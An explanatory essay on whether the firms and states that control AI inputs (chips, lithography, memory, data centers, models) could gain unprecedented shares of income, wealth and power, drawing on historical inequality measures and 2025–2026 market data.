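# Inequality of Wealth and Power When a Few Control Advanced AI

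## What concentration means, and the argument in outline

Building and running advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes minerals, chipmaking machines, chips, data centers, electricity and trained models, and a few firms and states hold most of them. Some economists and AI executives argue that whoever holds these inputs could end up with a larger share of income, wealth and political power than any group on record. Others expect competition to pass most of the gains on to customers. Both camps use "advanced AI" to mean, roughly, systems that can do much of the work people are now paid for. The strongest versions of the first argument assume full automation, meaning that machines can do all of that work at lower cost.

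Part of the dispute is older than AI. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war intervenes, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Many economists rejected this as an account of the past, arguing that as machines accumulate, each extra machine becomes less useful and each worker more valuable, so wages rise and limit inequality. Trammell and Patel accepted that objection in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) but argued that it will no longer hold with AI, because machines that need no workers stay useful however many there are.

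### Owning, renting and deciding

AI depends on several kinds of input. Minerals such as silicon, copper and the rare earths go into chips and the equipment around them. Chipmaking machines, above all the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, limit how fine a chip's circuits can be. Chips do the arithmetic. Data centers house thousands of chips, with the cooling and cabling they need. All of this uses so much electricity that power supply is itself a constraint. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat these as separate markets and judge the markets for chips and for cloud computing (rented data center capacity) substantially more concentrated than the market for models.

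Owning one of these inputs means holding legal title to it and receiving what it earns. Renting means paying to use it for a time. Control is the power to decide what the asset does and for whom, and it can belong to the owner, the tenant or somebody else. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reported in May that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was renting a data center from Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds rival models. Musk keeps the data center and collects the rent, while Anthropic can choose which models run there until the lease ends.

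Investment does not always bring control either. Microsoft put money into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but Goldstein and Salib point out that it neither owns nor controls the company outright, and that the two are in conflict about as often as they collaborate. ChatGPT's more than 900 million users can use a model but have no say over its price or behavior. A government can overrule everyone in the chain, for instance by banning an export. So ownership is the right measure for questions about income, since owners receive the earnings, and control is the right measure for questions about power.

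### Income, wealth and power

Income is what a person receives in a year from work and assets. Wealth is the value of what a person owns minus debts. Power is harder to define, but here it means the ability to make other people, including governments, do what one wants. Market concentration, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) measures by the largest firms' share of an industry's sales, is different from all three.

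A market can be highly concentrated without adding much to income inequality, and carrots are a good example. Two companies, Bolthouse and Grimmway, grow at least 60 percent of America's fresh carrots, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Inside the two companies that dominate the U.S. carrot crop*. That is about as concentrated as the leading edge of AI. But the market is worth $1.4 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion, less than one dollar in every 20,000, so Trammell and Patel can say that this near-duopoly adds very little to income inequality. The companies do have local power. In 2022 they accounted for 67 percent of the water use in California's Cuyama Valley, and neighbors called for a boycott.

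Goldstein and Salib describe a case in which AI companies have great power but earn little profit. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent of it as profit. Their combined profit would be $400 billion, about 0.06 percent of world output. Goldstein and Salib think such a world might have less wealth inequality than today's, but they still call the companies immensely powerful. They also concede that the surplus could go to a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a dominant chip manufacturer.

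### The measures

The Gini coefficient measures the inequality of a whole population in one number. It is the average gap in income over all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth; about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

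The Gini coefficient, which summarizes inequality in a single number, can be the same for very different distributions. If the richer half of a country shares all the income equally and the poorer half gets nothing, the Gini is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if 1 percent of people split 51 percent of the income equally and everyone else shares the rest equally. In the second case almost nobody is destitute, but a tiny group has more than everyone else combined. An argument about a few owners is therefore better served by top shares, meaning the percentage of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

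The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labor share is the part that goes to workers. Capital here means everything productive other than labor, from a barber's scissors to a data center. Trammell and Patel put the historical capital share in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent.

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what was needed to bring an asset or service into use, earned because the thing is scarce or protected. If someone would dig and run a desert well for $10 a day but can sell the water for $100 a day, the other $90 is rent, and it shrinks as others dig wells nearby. Rent is not always bad, since patents create it on purpose to reward invention. But it makes a rising capital share harder to interpret. The share can rise because machines replace workers or because the owners of something scarce charge more for it, and the two have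 different remedies.

### An identity for top incomes

All income goes either to owners of capital or to workers, so the share of any group breaks down exactly:

*group's share of income = capital share × its share of capital + labor share × its share of wages*

Suppose, for illustration, that the richest 1 percent own 35 percent of capital and earn 8 percent of wages. If 35 percent of national income goes to capital, they get 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent of national income, from their assets and 0.65 × 0.08, or about 5 percent, from work, for a total of about 17 percent. If automation raised the capital share to 95 percent and nothing else changed, they would get about 33 percent from their assets and almost nothing from wages, for a total of about 34 percent.

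So the top group's share doubles without anyone buying or selling anything. However far automation goes, though, it cannot raise that share above 35 percent, the fraction of capital the group started with, unless ownership also becomes more concentrated.

| Capital share of national income | Top 1% own 35% of capital | Top 1% own 60% of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17% | 26% |
| 95% | 34% | 57% |

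*Share of national income going to the top 1 percent, if they earn 8 percent of wages throughout.*

In this example, automation alone adds about 16 points and narrower ownership alone adds about 9, but together they add 40 because each increases the other's effect.

The identity is bookkeeping and does not explain causes. It also uses the group's share of capital in place of its share of capital income, and the two are equal only if everyone earns the same return. If the top 1 percent earned returns 50 percent higher than everyone else's, their 35 percent of capital would bring in about 45 percent of capital income, and the 34 percent would become 43 percent.

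### The seven premises

The economist Brian Albrecht complained in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, that he kept losing track of the parts of their argument. The wider case about control of AI has even more parts, so it is easier to judge as a list.

1. A few firms and states hold the AI inputs. Several stages of production are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that one of them can stop or tax the rest.
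2. Their lead lasts. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find economies of scale and scope that may push the market for AI models toward fewer firms. Goldstein and Salib answer that cheaper followers match the leading models within about six months.
3. Income moves from workers to owners. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* cites six models of automation, published between 2018 and 2024, in which the labor share falls toward zero once automation goes far enough. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, call the end point capital dominance and derive the condition for reaching it. If some essential work still needs people, the labor share could rise instead.
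4. The owners stay few. Rich households save more, and they can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors.
5. Poorer countries cannot catch up. They have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and putting underused workers to work with it, and that route closes if workers are no longer what production lacks.
6. Economic control becomes political power. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, argues that democracy rests in the end on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that citizens without that leverage may lose their influence.
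7. Redistribution fails. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, so the argument needs them to be unwilling or unable, perhaps because capital moves abroad to escape the tax.

How much hangs on the last premise is easy to see from the example above. With the top 1 percent at 34 percent of income, a tax of half of everybody's income, paid back in equal amounts per person, would bring them down to about 17 percent, if the tax changed nothing else. (It probably would change other things, saving above all.)

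Different conclusions depend on different premises. Trammell and Patel's argument does not require a monopoly. If machines replace workers and few people own machines, income concentrates even when AI companies compete fiercely. Monopoly matters more for who becomes an owner and for political power, which could come from controlling the inputs even if wages held up. None of the premises implies that ordinary people become poorer in absolute terms. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high under full automation while making up almost none of total income.

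### Who worries and who doubts

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is describing his own industry. His essay treats the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from lost jobs and unequal incomes. He can imagine AI, chip and software companies with a combined value of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported that Amodei said a month later that power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the essay both sincere and a "novella-length marketing message" for a company that sells itself on safety.

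Many experts share the executive's worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers, over three rounds. One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", meaning that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful systems, and so increases inequality. The experts who rated this risk gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the three highest-rated risks. They put the chance that it causes catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18 percent if governments and organizations carry on as they are, and at 11 percent if they make cost-effective efforts to prevent it. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns,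 23.5 percent picked power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often.

Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy, and different experts may have had different items in mind. The experts' percentages are averages of personal judgment, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 25 percent around the 18 percent figure. The definition also combines power and inequality, so a rating doesn't show which of the two an expert feared.

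The economist Noah Smith has become more worried about concentration. In December 2025 he wondered whether AI would end up as a vital business with low margins, like airlines or solar power. By April 2026, in the Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he thought two companies were pulling ahead, helped by demand for coding agents and by a cybersecurity arms race in which attackers and defenders both need the best model. He acknowledged that other companies might still catch up.

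Goldstein and Salib are the main doubters of a lasting lead. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, doubts the later steps. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume both that AI does everything and that today's property law survives. Economists as a group expect wealth to become much less concentrated than the argument predicts. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* forecast that the richest tenth of American households would increase their share of national wealth from 71.2 percent to 75 percent by 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

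Writers disagree even about how concentrated wealth already is. Amodei holds that concentration is unprecedented, because Musk's fortune of roughly $700 billion is a larger fraction of US output than John D. Rockefeller's was in the Gilded Age, when it was about 2 percent. Paul Krugman, writing for the Stone Center (2025) half a year earlier, judged that the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans hold about the same share of the nation's wealth as their counterparts did around 1900. Both can be right, since Amodei compares one man's fortune with national output, while Krugman measures a whole class's share of national wealth.

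## How unequal past societies have been

The record for inequality depends on how it is measured. For income within one country, the highest estimate is a Gini coefficient of 0.75, which *The Social Implications of Sugar* (Burnard, Panza and Williamson, 2017) calculates for the slave colony of Jamaica around 1774. The highest figures from modern household surveys are about 0.68. For wealth, the closest to a record is Britain just before the First World War, when the richest tenth owned about 90 percent of all wealth, according to Piketty's 2013 book. Rockefeller long held the record for the largest American fortune relative to the size of the economy, but by most estimates Musk has now passed him.

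Comparisons across centuries also have to account for how rich each society was. Ancient Rome was too poor to have a Gini much above 0.4, while a rich country today could have a far higher one.

### The most inequality a society can sustain

No society can sustain a Gini of 1, because one person would have all the income and everyone else would starve. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011) calculated the highest Gini possible if everyone survives, which they call the inequality possibility frontier.

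In an example society of 100 people, each person needs 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050 units, 99 people need 990 of them and the last person can take 60. That person has six times as much as anyone else, yet the Gini coefficient is only 0.047. If total income grows to 2,000 units while the 99 stay at subsistence, the rich person takes 1,010 and the Gini rises to 0.495.

The general formula follows from the same setup. Let *s* be subsistence income, *a* the average income as a multiple of subsistence, and *e* the elite's fraction of the population. Everyone outside the elite gets *s*. The elite shares what is left, so each member gets *s* plus (*a* − 1)*s*/*e*. When there are only two classes and everyone within a class earns the same, the Gini is the gap between the two incomes, multiplied by both population shares and divided by the average income. The gap is (*a*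 − 1)*s*/*e*, the population shares are *e* and 1 − *e*, and the average income is *as*, which gives:

*maximum Gini = (1 − e) × (a − 1)/a*

If the elite is tiny, 1 − *e* is almost 1 and the maximum is about (*a* − 1)/*a*, which is also the share of total income left over once everyone has enough to survive. The maximum is 0.5 when average income is twice subsistence and 0.98 when it is 50 times subsistence. Going from 50 to 100 times adds only 0.01.

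### How much of it elites have taken

Milanovic and colleagues then divided each society's actual Gini by its maximum possible Gini. The result, which they call the extraction ratio, measures how much of the possible inequality the elite turned into actual inequality. They estimated it for 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947.

Most of these 28 societies had no household surveys, so the inequality estimates for 18 of them come from social tables, which list classes with each one's size and average income. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688 has 31 classes, from paupers and vagrants up to lords, while the table for China in 1880 has three.

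| Society | Average income (multiple of subsistence) | Maximum Gini | Actual Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 75% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Moghul India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 113% |
| New Spain (mainly Mexico), about 1790 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 106% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 61% |
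| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Brazil, 2002 | 13.9 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 63% |
| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Sweden, 2000 | 52.2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 28% |

*Selected estimates by Milanovic and colleagues, with subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices.*

The average Gini of the 28 pre-industrial societies was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the modern countries on roughly the same territory. By that measure, industrialization made little difference. But the average extraction ratio, which is the share elites take of the most they could take, was 77 percent in the old societies and is 44 percent in their modern counterparts. The most they could take is now much larger.

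Some of these estimates are fragile, and those for poor societies depend heavily on the subsistence figure. At the $400 a year used by the economic historian Angus Maddison, Rome's maximum Gini would fall to 0.37 and its extraction ratio would rise from 75 percent to about 107 percent. Gini estimates also get revised. In the table, England's extraction ratio falls between 1290 and 1801, although its Gini rises. Burnard and colleagues cite a later Gini estimate of 0.59 for England in 1802, which would return the ratio to its 1290 level of about 69 percent.

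A ratio above 100 percent should be impossible. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that such ratios reflect measurement error, or that people lived below subsistence for a time by borrowing or selling what they owned, and in the worst cases died. They also concede that people at subsistence may revolt, so the minimum an elite has to leave them depends partly on politics.

The highest Gini the United States could have while everyone still had enough to survive is already close to 1, so further growth would hardly raise it. The actual American Gini is near 0.4, and it would have to be about 0.74 to match the extraction ratio of the early Roman Empire. The value of people's work, taxes and politics, rather than scarcity, keep it lower. The argument about AI is largely about whether these limits on inequality would last.

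### The highest income Ginis

Burnard and colleagues built their estimate for Jamaica using a social table with 23 groups, from owners of large sugar estates to enslaved field workers. Enslaved people made up more than 90 percent of the population. The richest tenth took 65 percent of all income, compared with 45 percent in England and 38 percent in the American South. They counted what an owner spent on an enslaved person's upkeep as that person's income. It came to about 30 percent of what the person produced, compared with 52 to 61 percent in the American South. Even among free Jamaicans the Gini was 0.73, probably because free laborers had to compete with slave labor.

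Jamaica was beyond the possibility frontier. Food was so scarce and work so hard that the enslaved population could not sustain itself, and planters replaced the dead by buying more captives from Africa. The frontier therefore limits inequality only when the elite needs its existing population to survive. This bears on AI because full automation would also free owners from depending on particular workers. But automation would not by itself push anyone below subsistence, and an automated economy would be far richer than Jamaica's was.

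The estimate leaves out the earnings of white and free black women, for whom there are few records. It also treats everyone within a group as having the same income, which makes the Gini too low.

Trammell and Patel give a lower figure, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014, as the highest income Gini recorded in any country and year. But that World Bank figure measures household consumption, not income. Consumption is usually more equal than income because richer households save a larger share of what they earn, as Our World in Data's *Gini coefficient* page explains. The World Bank measures income in most rich countries and consumption in most others, so its country rankings mix the two.

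UNU-WIDER's *Reducing inequalities in South Africa* (2019) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.66 for household income per person in the same year, down from 0.68 in 1993. The World Bank's *Inequality in Southern Africa* reports 0.68 for 2008 and 0.67 for 2018, even though it measures consumption rather than income. So 0.68 is a better figure to use than 0.63, which is not the highest even for South Africa.

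Ginis measured before and after redistribution are not directly comparable. The World Bank estimates that South Africa's Gini would be about 0.20 higher without its social transfers and social spending. Trammell and Patel's illustrative 0.95 for a fully automated economy assumes no such redistribution, so comparing it with South Africa's 0.63 somewhat overstates the increase. Even so, 0.95 would be higher than any Gini on record.

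### Wealth at the top

Wealth is more concentrated than income in every time and place with data, according to Trammell and Patel, so the highest recorded shares are higher for wealth. In his book, Piketty estimated that the richest 1 percent of Britons held close to 70 percent of all wealth around 1910, and the richest tenth held 90 percent. In the United States at that time, he estimated, the richest 1 percent held roughly 45 percent and the richest tenth roughly 80 percent.

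The richest tenth of American households now hold about 71 percent of the country's wealth. Their share was higher in 1910, at the end of the Gilded Age, the period of new industrial fortunes between the Civil War and the First World War. Economists forecast that it will be 75 percent in 2050, which would still be below the 1910 level.

Krugman (2025) finds that the top 0.01 percent, one American in ten thousand, again hold about the same share of wealth as in 1900. Both findings can hold if middle-class families, who own homes and retirement accounts, have gained at the expense of rich people below the top 0.01 percent.

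Krugman also explains that nobody knows the top shares precisely, because a survey of 10,000 people might reach one member of the top 0.01 percent and some of the very rich hide assets in tax havens. Researchers also disagree about whether to count pension rights, including Social Security, as wealth. Those who count them find a smaller rise in concentration since 1980, although almost all find a rise.

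The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest 0.001 percent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. The richest tenth own 75 percent of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. The top 0.001 percent's share of the world's wealth grew from almost 4 percent in 1995 to over 6 percent. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that members of this group have almost €1 billion each on average and a person in the poorer half has about €6,500, a ratio of roughly 150,000 to 1.

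A rise since 1995 does not show whether today's share is a record, because 1995 was not a high point. The data are also incomplete. The World Inequality Lab complains that many countries publish no reliable figures on income and wealth and some of the largest economies withhold their tax statistics.

### The largest fortunes

Economists usually compare fortunes from different periods by dividing each one by the country's gross domestic product (GDP) at the time, the value of everything it produced in a year. MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026) put Musk at 3.1 percent of US GDP in October. It put Rockefeller at 2.3 percent, based on a biographer's figure of $900 million in 1913. Amodei's figure for Rockefeller is about 2 percent, and The Economist's is about 1.5 percent.

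| Fortune | Value | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Carnegie, 1901 | $250 million | 1.1% |
| John D. Rockefeller, 1913 | $900 million | 2.3% |
| Elon Musk, June 2026 (peak) | $1.32 trillion | 4.1% |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | under $700 billion | under 2.2% |
| Elon Musk, October 2026 | $1.02 trillion | 3.1% |
| Elon Musk, December 2026 | $890 billion | 2.7% |
| Jeff Bezos, December 2026 | $377 billion | 1.2% |

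*Values from MarketWatch and, for December, from Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). Shares for 2026 use GDP of $32.56 trillion.*

Whether Musk's fortune is a larger share of GDP than Rockefeller's was can depend on the month and on which estimate of Rockefeller's fortune is used. Musk became the first trillionaire on June 12, when shares in his rocket company SpaceX began trading. By MarketWatch's figures, his fortune had fallen below Rockefeller's as a share of GDP by August and was above it again by October. By The Economist's lower estimate for Rockefeller, Musk stayed ahead throughout.

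Estimates of the largest fortunes swing because rankings multiply the number of shares a person owns by the latest price. Nobody could sell that many shares without pushing the price down. On Bloomberg's index, Musk's fortune fell from $891 billion to $813 billion between November 12 and 25, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Rankings also differ over what to count. MarketWatch puts Musk's stake in SpaceX at 48.4 percent counting unvested performance awards, which most calculations of personal wealth leave out. Carnegie's figure is unusual because it is roughly what he received when he sold his steel company in 1901, although historians dispute the exact amount.

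The method of adjusting for time changes the result even more. Adjusted for consumer prices, Rockefeller's $900 million would be $30.4 billion today, and Musk in October was about 34 times richer. Scaled by GDP, it would be $742 billion, and Musk was about 1.4 times richer. Adjusting for prices is right for comparing how much each man could buy, but scaling by GDP is better for comparing their wealth relative to the economies of their time, which is closer to the question of power.

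Dividing a fortune by GDP can also mislead, because a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. AP (2026) noted that a trillion dollars is more than twice South Africa's annual GDP, but South Africa produces its GDP anew each year. A fortune worth 3.1 percent of GDP that earned 5 percent a year would bring in less than 0.2 percent of GDP annually, so even the largest fortune on record adds little to income inequality by itself.

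### Measuring the power of tycoons

Wealth is only one source of power. In the financial panic of 1907, J. P. Morgan in effect acted as America's central bank because he had power over so much of the financial system. In 2026 The Economist tried to measure power more broadly in *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* For each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, it picked the five people who did most to control, distribute and popularize the technology. It scored them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and how firmly they controlled the business. To make the eras comparable, it scaled the figures by a benchmark such as GDP or population.

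Henry Ford came first. He was worth well over 1 percent of GDP, his company employed about 0.15 percent of all Americans in 1925, and his family owned all of it after he bought out the minority shareholders in 1919. Bezos came fourth, Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh, and The Economist credits their places mainly to retail, to cars and rockets, and to social media, respectively. The three men whose power comes most directly from AI all finished in the bottom half: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work. Altman's board briefly removed him in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has bosses above him.

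The Economist calls its ranking "only our best estimate". Data on the early tycoons are poor, partly because many disguised their fortunes, and the score for corporate control is a matter of judgment. That score probably affects the ranking a lot. Amazon employs more than a million Americans, about 0.3 percent of the population and twice the share that Ford employed, so Henry Ford's lead over Jeff Bezos must come from something else, most likely his complete ownership of his company.

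The index also compares tycoons whose careers are over with men who are still building theirs. Ford Motor Company was making about $1 billion a year in today's money ten years after it was founded, while OpenAI had yet to make a profit at the same age. The Economist accepts that the men behind AI may be years from the height of their power, and that few earlier tycoons could have shaped so many industries at once.

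Employment is the least suitable measure for AI. It made sense for Ford, whose power over the country came partly from the wages he paid, but AI labs need few skilled people and a great deal of computing power. If their systems replaced much of the workforce, the companies could gain power over the whole economy while employing almost nobody, and their leaders would score close to zero on this measure.

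## Who holds the chips, materials and computing power

Most AI labs rent their computing power from cloud companies, which own the data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five operators of very large data centers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia and a few others design the chips in these data centers, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. China refines several of the metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need. Some earlier stages of chip production have a single dominant supplier.

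### From minerals to data centers

Chipmakers need only small amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium, but have few sources for them. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the largest producer of germanium metal. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are used in strong magnets, including those that position silicon wafers inside lithography machines. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at 91 percent and of magnet production at 94 percent.

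China controls refining more than it controls ore. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum, so any country with an alumina refinery could extract it. Few do, because the market is small and Chinese gallium is cheap.

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need to print the finest circuits. The machines took about two decades to develop. In 2024 ASML's operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs but before interest and tax, was about 32 percent. That is low for a monopolist, perhaps because only a handful of customers buy these machines and each can bargain.

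The largest of those customers is TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or maker of chips that other companies design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips in AI data centers. TSMC also does much of the packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Its operating margin was about 46 percent in 2024. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but moving production takes years. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and started volume production there only at the end of 2024, even though it already ran the same process in Taiwan.

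AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it in quantity. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that SK hynix has almost half the market, according to the bank Nomura, and that the company says demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company has long-term contracts with 14 large customers and considers its output effectively sold out for three years. In its own results, SK hynix (2026) forecasts a shortage through 2030 because the technology is difficult and new plants take a long time to build. The company gains if customers believe this forecast, but their long-term contracts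 suggest that they also expect a shortage.

Nvidia designs the chips that make up more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. A large buyer can replace Nvidia at least in part, as Google has done with its tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI finds that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. But after a decade of using them, Google still accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of Google's cloud customers prefer Nvidia's chips, and one analyst claims that Google could not get enough TPUs.

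Electricity has thousands of suppliers and no dominant one, but it is hard to get enough of it to one place on time. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, told investors that it installed more than 50,000 chips within weeks of getting access to suitable buildings, so the buildings and their power supply were the slow part. Local politics can also delay data centers, and many candidates campaigned against them in the November 2026 elections (Understanding AI, 2026).

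Building data centers mostly takes money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. All but Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in.

### Chokepoints and the largest profits

| Stage | Main suppliers | Leader's share | Profit margin | Time needed to replace the leader |
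|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and rare earths | China | 99% of gallium, 91% of rare-earth refining | – | past 2030 for rare earths, on current expectations |
| EUV lithography | ASML | all | 32% | ASML took about 20 years |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | most AI chips | 46% | over 4 years for one plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | almost half | 80% | shortage forecast through 2030 |
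| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | over 60% of compute | 56% | over 10 years for Google, and only in part |
| Electricity | thousands | small | – | depends on the local grid |
| Data centers | five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, others | Google, about 25% | – | weeks to install chips once a powered building exists |

*Operating margins for ASML and TSMC (2024) and SK hynix (third quarter of 2026). Nvidia's figure is its net margin, after tax, for the quarter to October 25, 2026.*

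Lithography and fabrication are clearly chokepoints. So is the refining of gallium and rare earths, where the dominant supplier is a state, China. Memory is a chokepoint as long as every plant is running at full capacity, because no rival could replace SK hynix's output. Nvidia can charge its customers high prices, but it cannot stop all of them from developing AI, because Google can train and run its models on its own chips. Data centers are not a chokepoint globally, although a lab that lost its main data center provider would struggle to find another.

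A company with fewer competitors does not necessarily earn a higher margin. ASML has no competitor in EUV and had the lowest margin of the four companies, while SK hynix has two strong competitors and kept 80 percent of its sales as operating profit because of the shortage. Competitors normally hold prices down by trying to win one another's customers, but they cannot take on new customers when their plants are full.

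SK hynix's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of its profit is economic rent. Over one year, its quarterly revenue rose from about 24 trillion to 105 trillion won, and its operating profit rose from 11 trillion to 83 trillion. Its costs grew by only about 8 trillion won, or 63 percent, so about 90 percent of the extra revenue became profit. The company also sold more advanced products, but most of the gain must come from higher prices, which its plants did not need in order to operate. The figure overstates the long-run rent, because memory makers have lost money in past gluts and investors want compensation for that risk.

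Nvidia probably earns the most in dollars. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), compared with about $30 billion for SK hynix. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it needs to spend less of its profit on plant. It has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that most of the increase is for memory. These purchases protect Nvidia from the shortage and leave less memory for current and potential competitors.

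Higher memory prices have not cut into Nvidia's profits so far. Its net income grew by 105 percent in a year and its revenue by 103 percent, so it must have passed the cost on to the companies that build data centers. For now, most of the rent goes to the chip and memory companies rather than to the owners of the computing power. Whether the owners profit depends on future AI sales. In October, AI sales were running at $345 billion a year, an amount the five hyperscalers invest in less than five months.

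### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. No register of chip ownership exists, so Epoch starts from sales. It estimates how many chips each maker sold from the maker's revenue, average prices and disclosures, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia does not disclose how much each customer buys, but it has said several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates, such as the research firm Omdia's count of 485,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft in 2024 and 224,000 for Meta, and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

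It then corrects for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to what the average price implies, is

*(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)*

Buyers with half the market and a 10 percent discount get about 6 percent more chips (0.95/0.90) than the same money would buy at the average price. Epoch also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the five companies' share of all compute is higher than their roughly 60 percent share of Nvidia's chips.

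To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each one's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software, which can matter as much as speed when a model is answering users. Countries' shares of computing power also depend on the unit used. China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute measured by electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's data, but its share of H100-equivalents is probably lower because Chinese companies rely more on chips that do less work per watt.

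Ownership is also sometimes a matter of judgment. Epoch credits a data center to the technology company that runs it, even if outside investors own part of it or lenders hold it as collateral. Epoch also cannot name the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips, and it has revised its estimates. An earlier version showed the five companies' share rising from about 60 percent to about two-thirds. The revision changed the latest figure by about four points, half the increase that the revised version reports, so it is more certain that the share rose than exactly how large it is.

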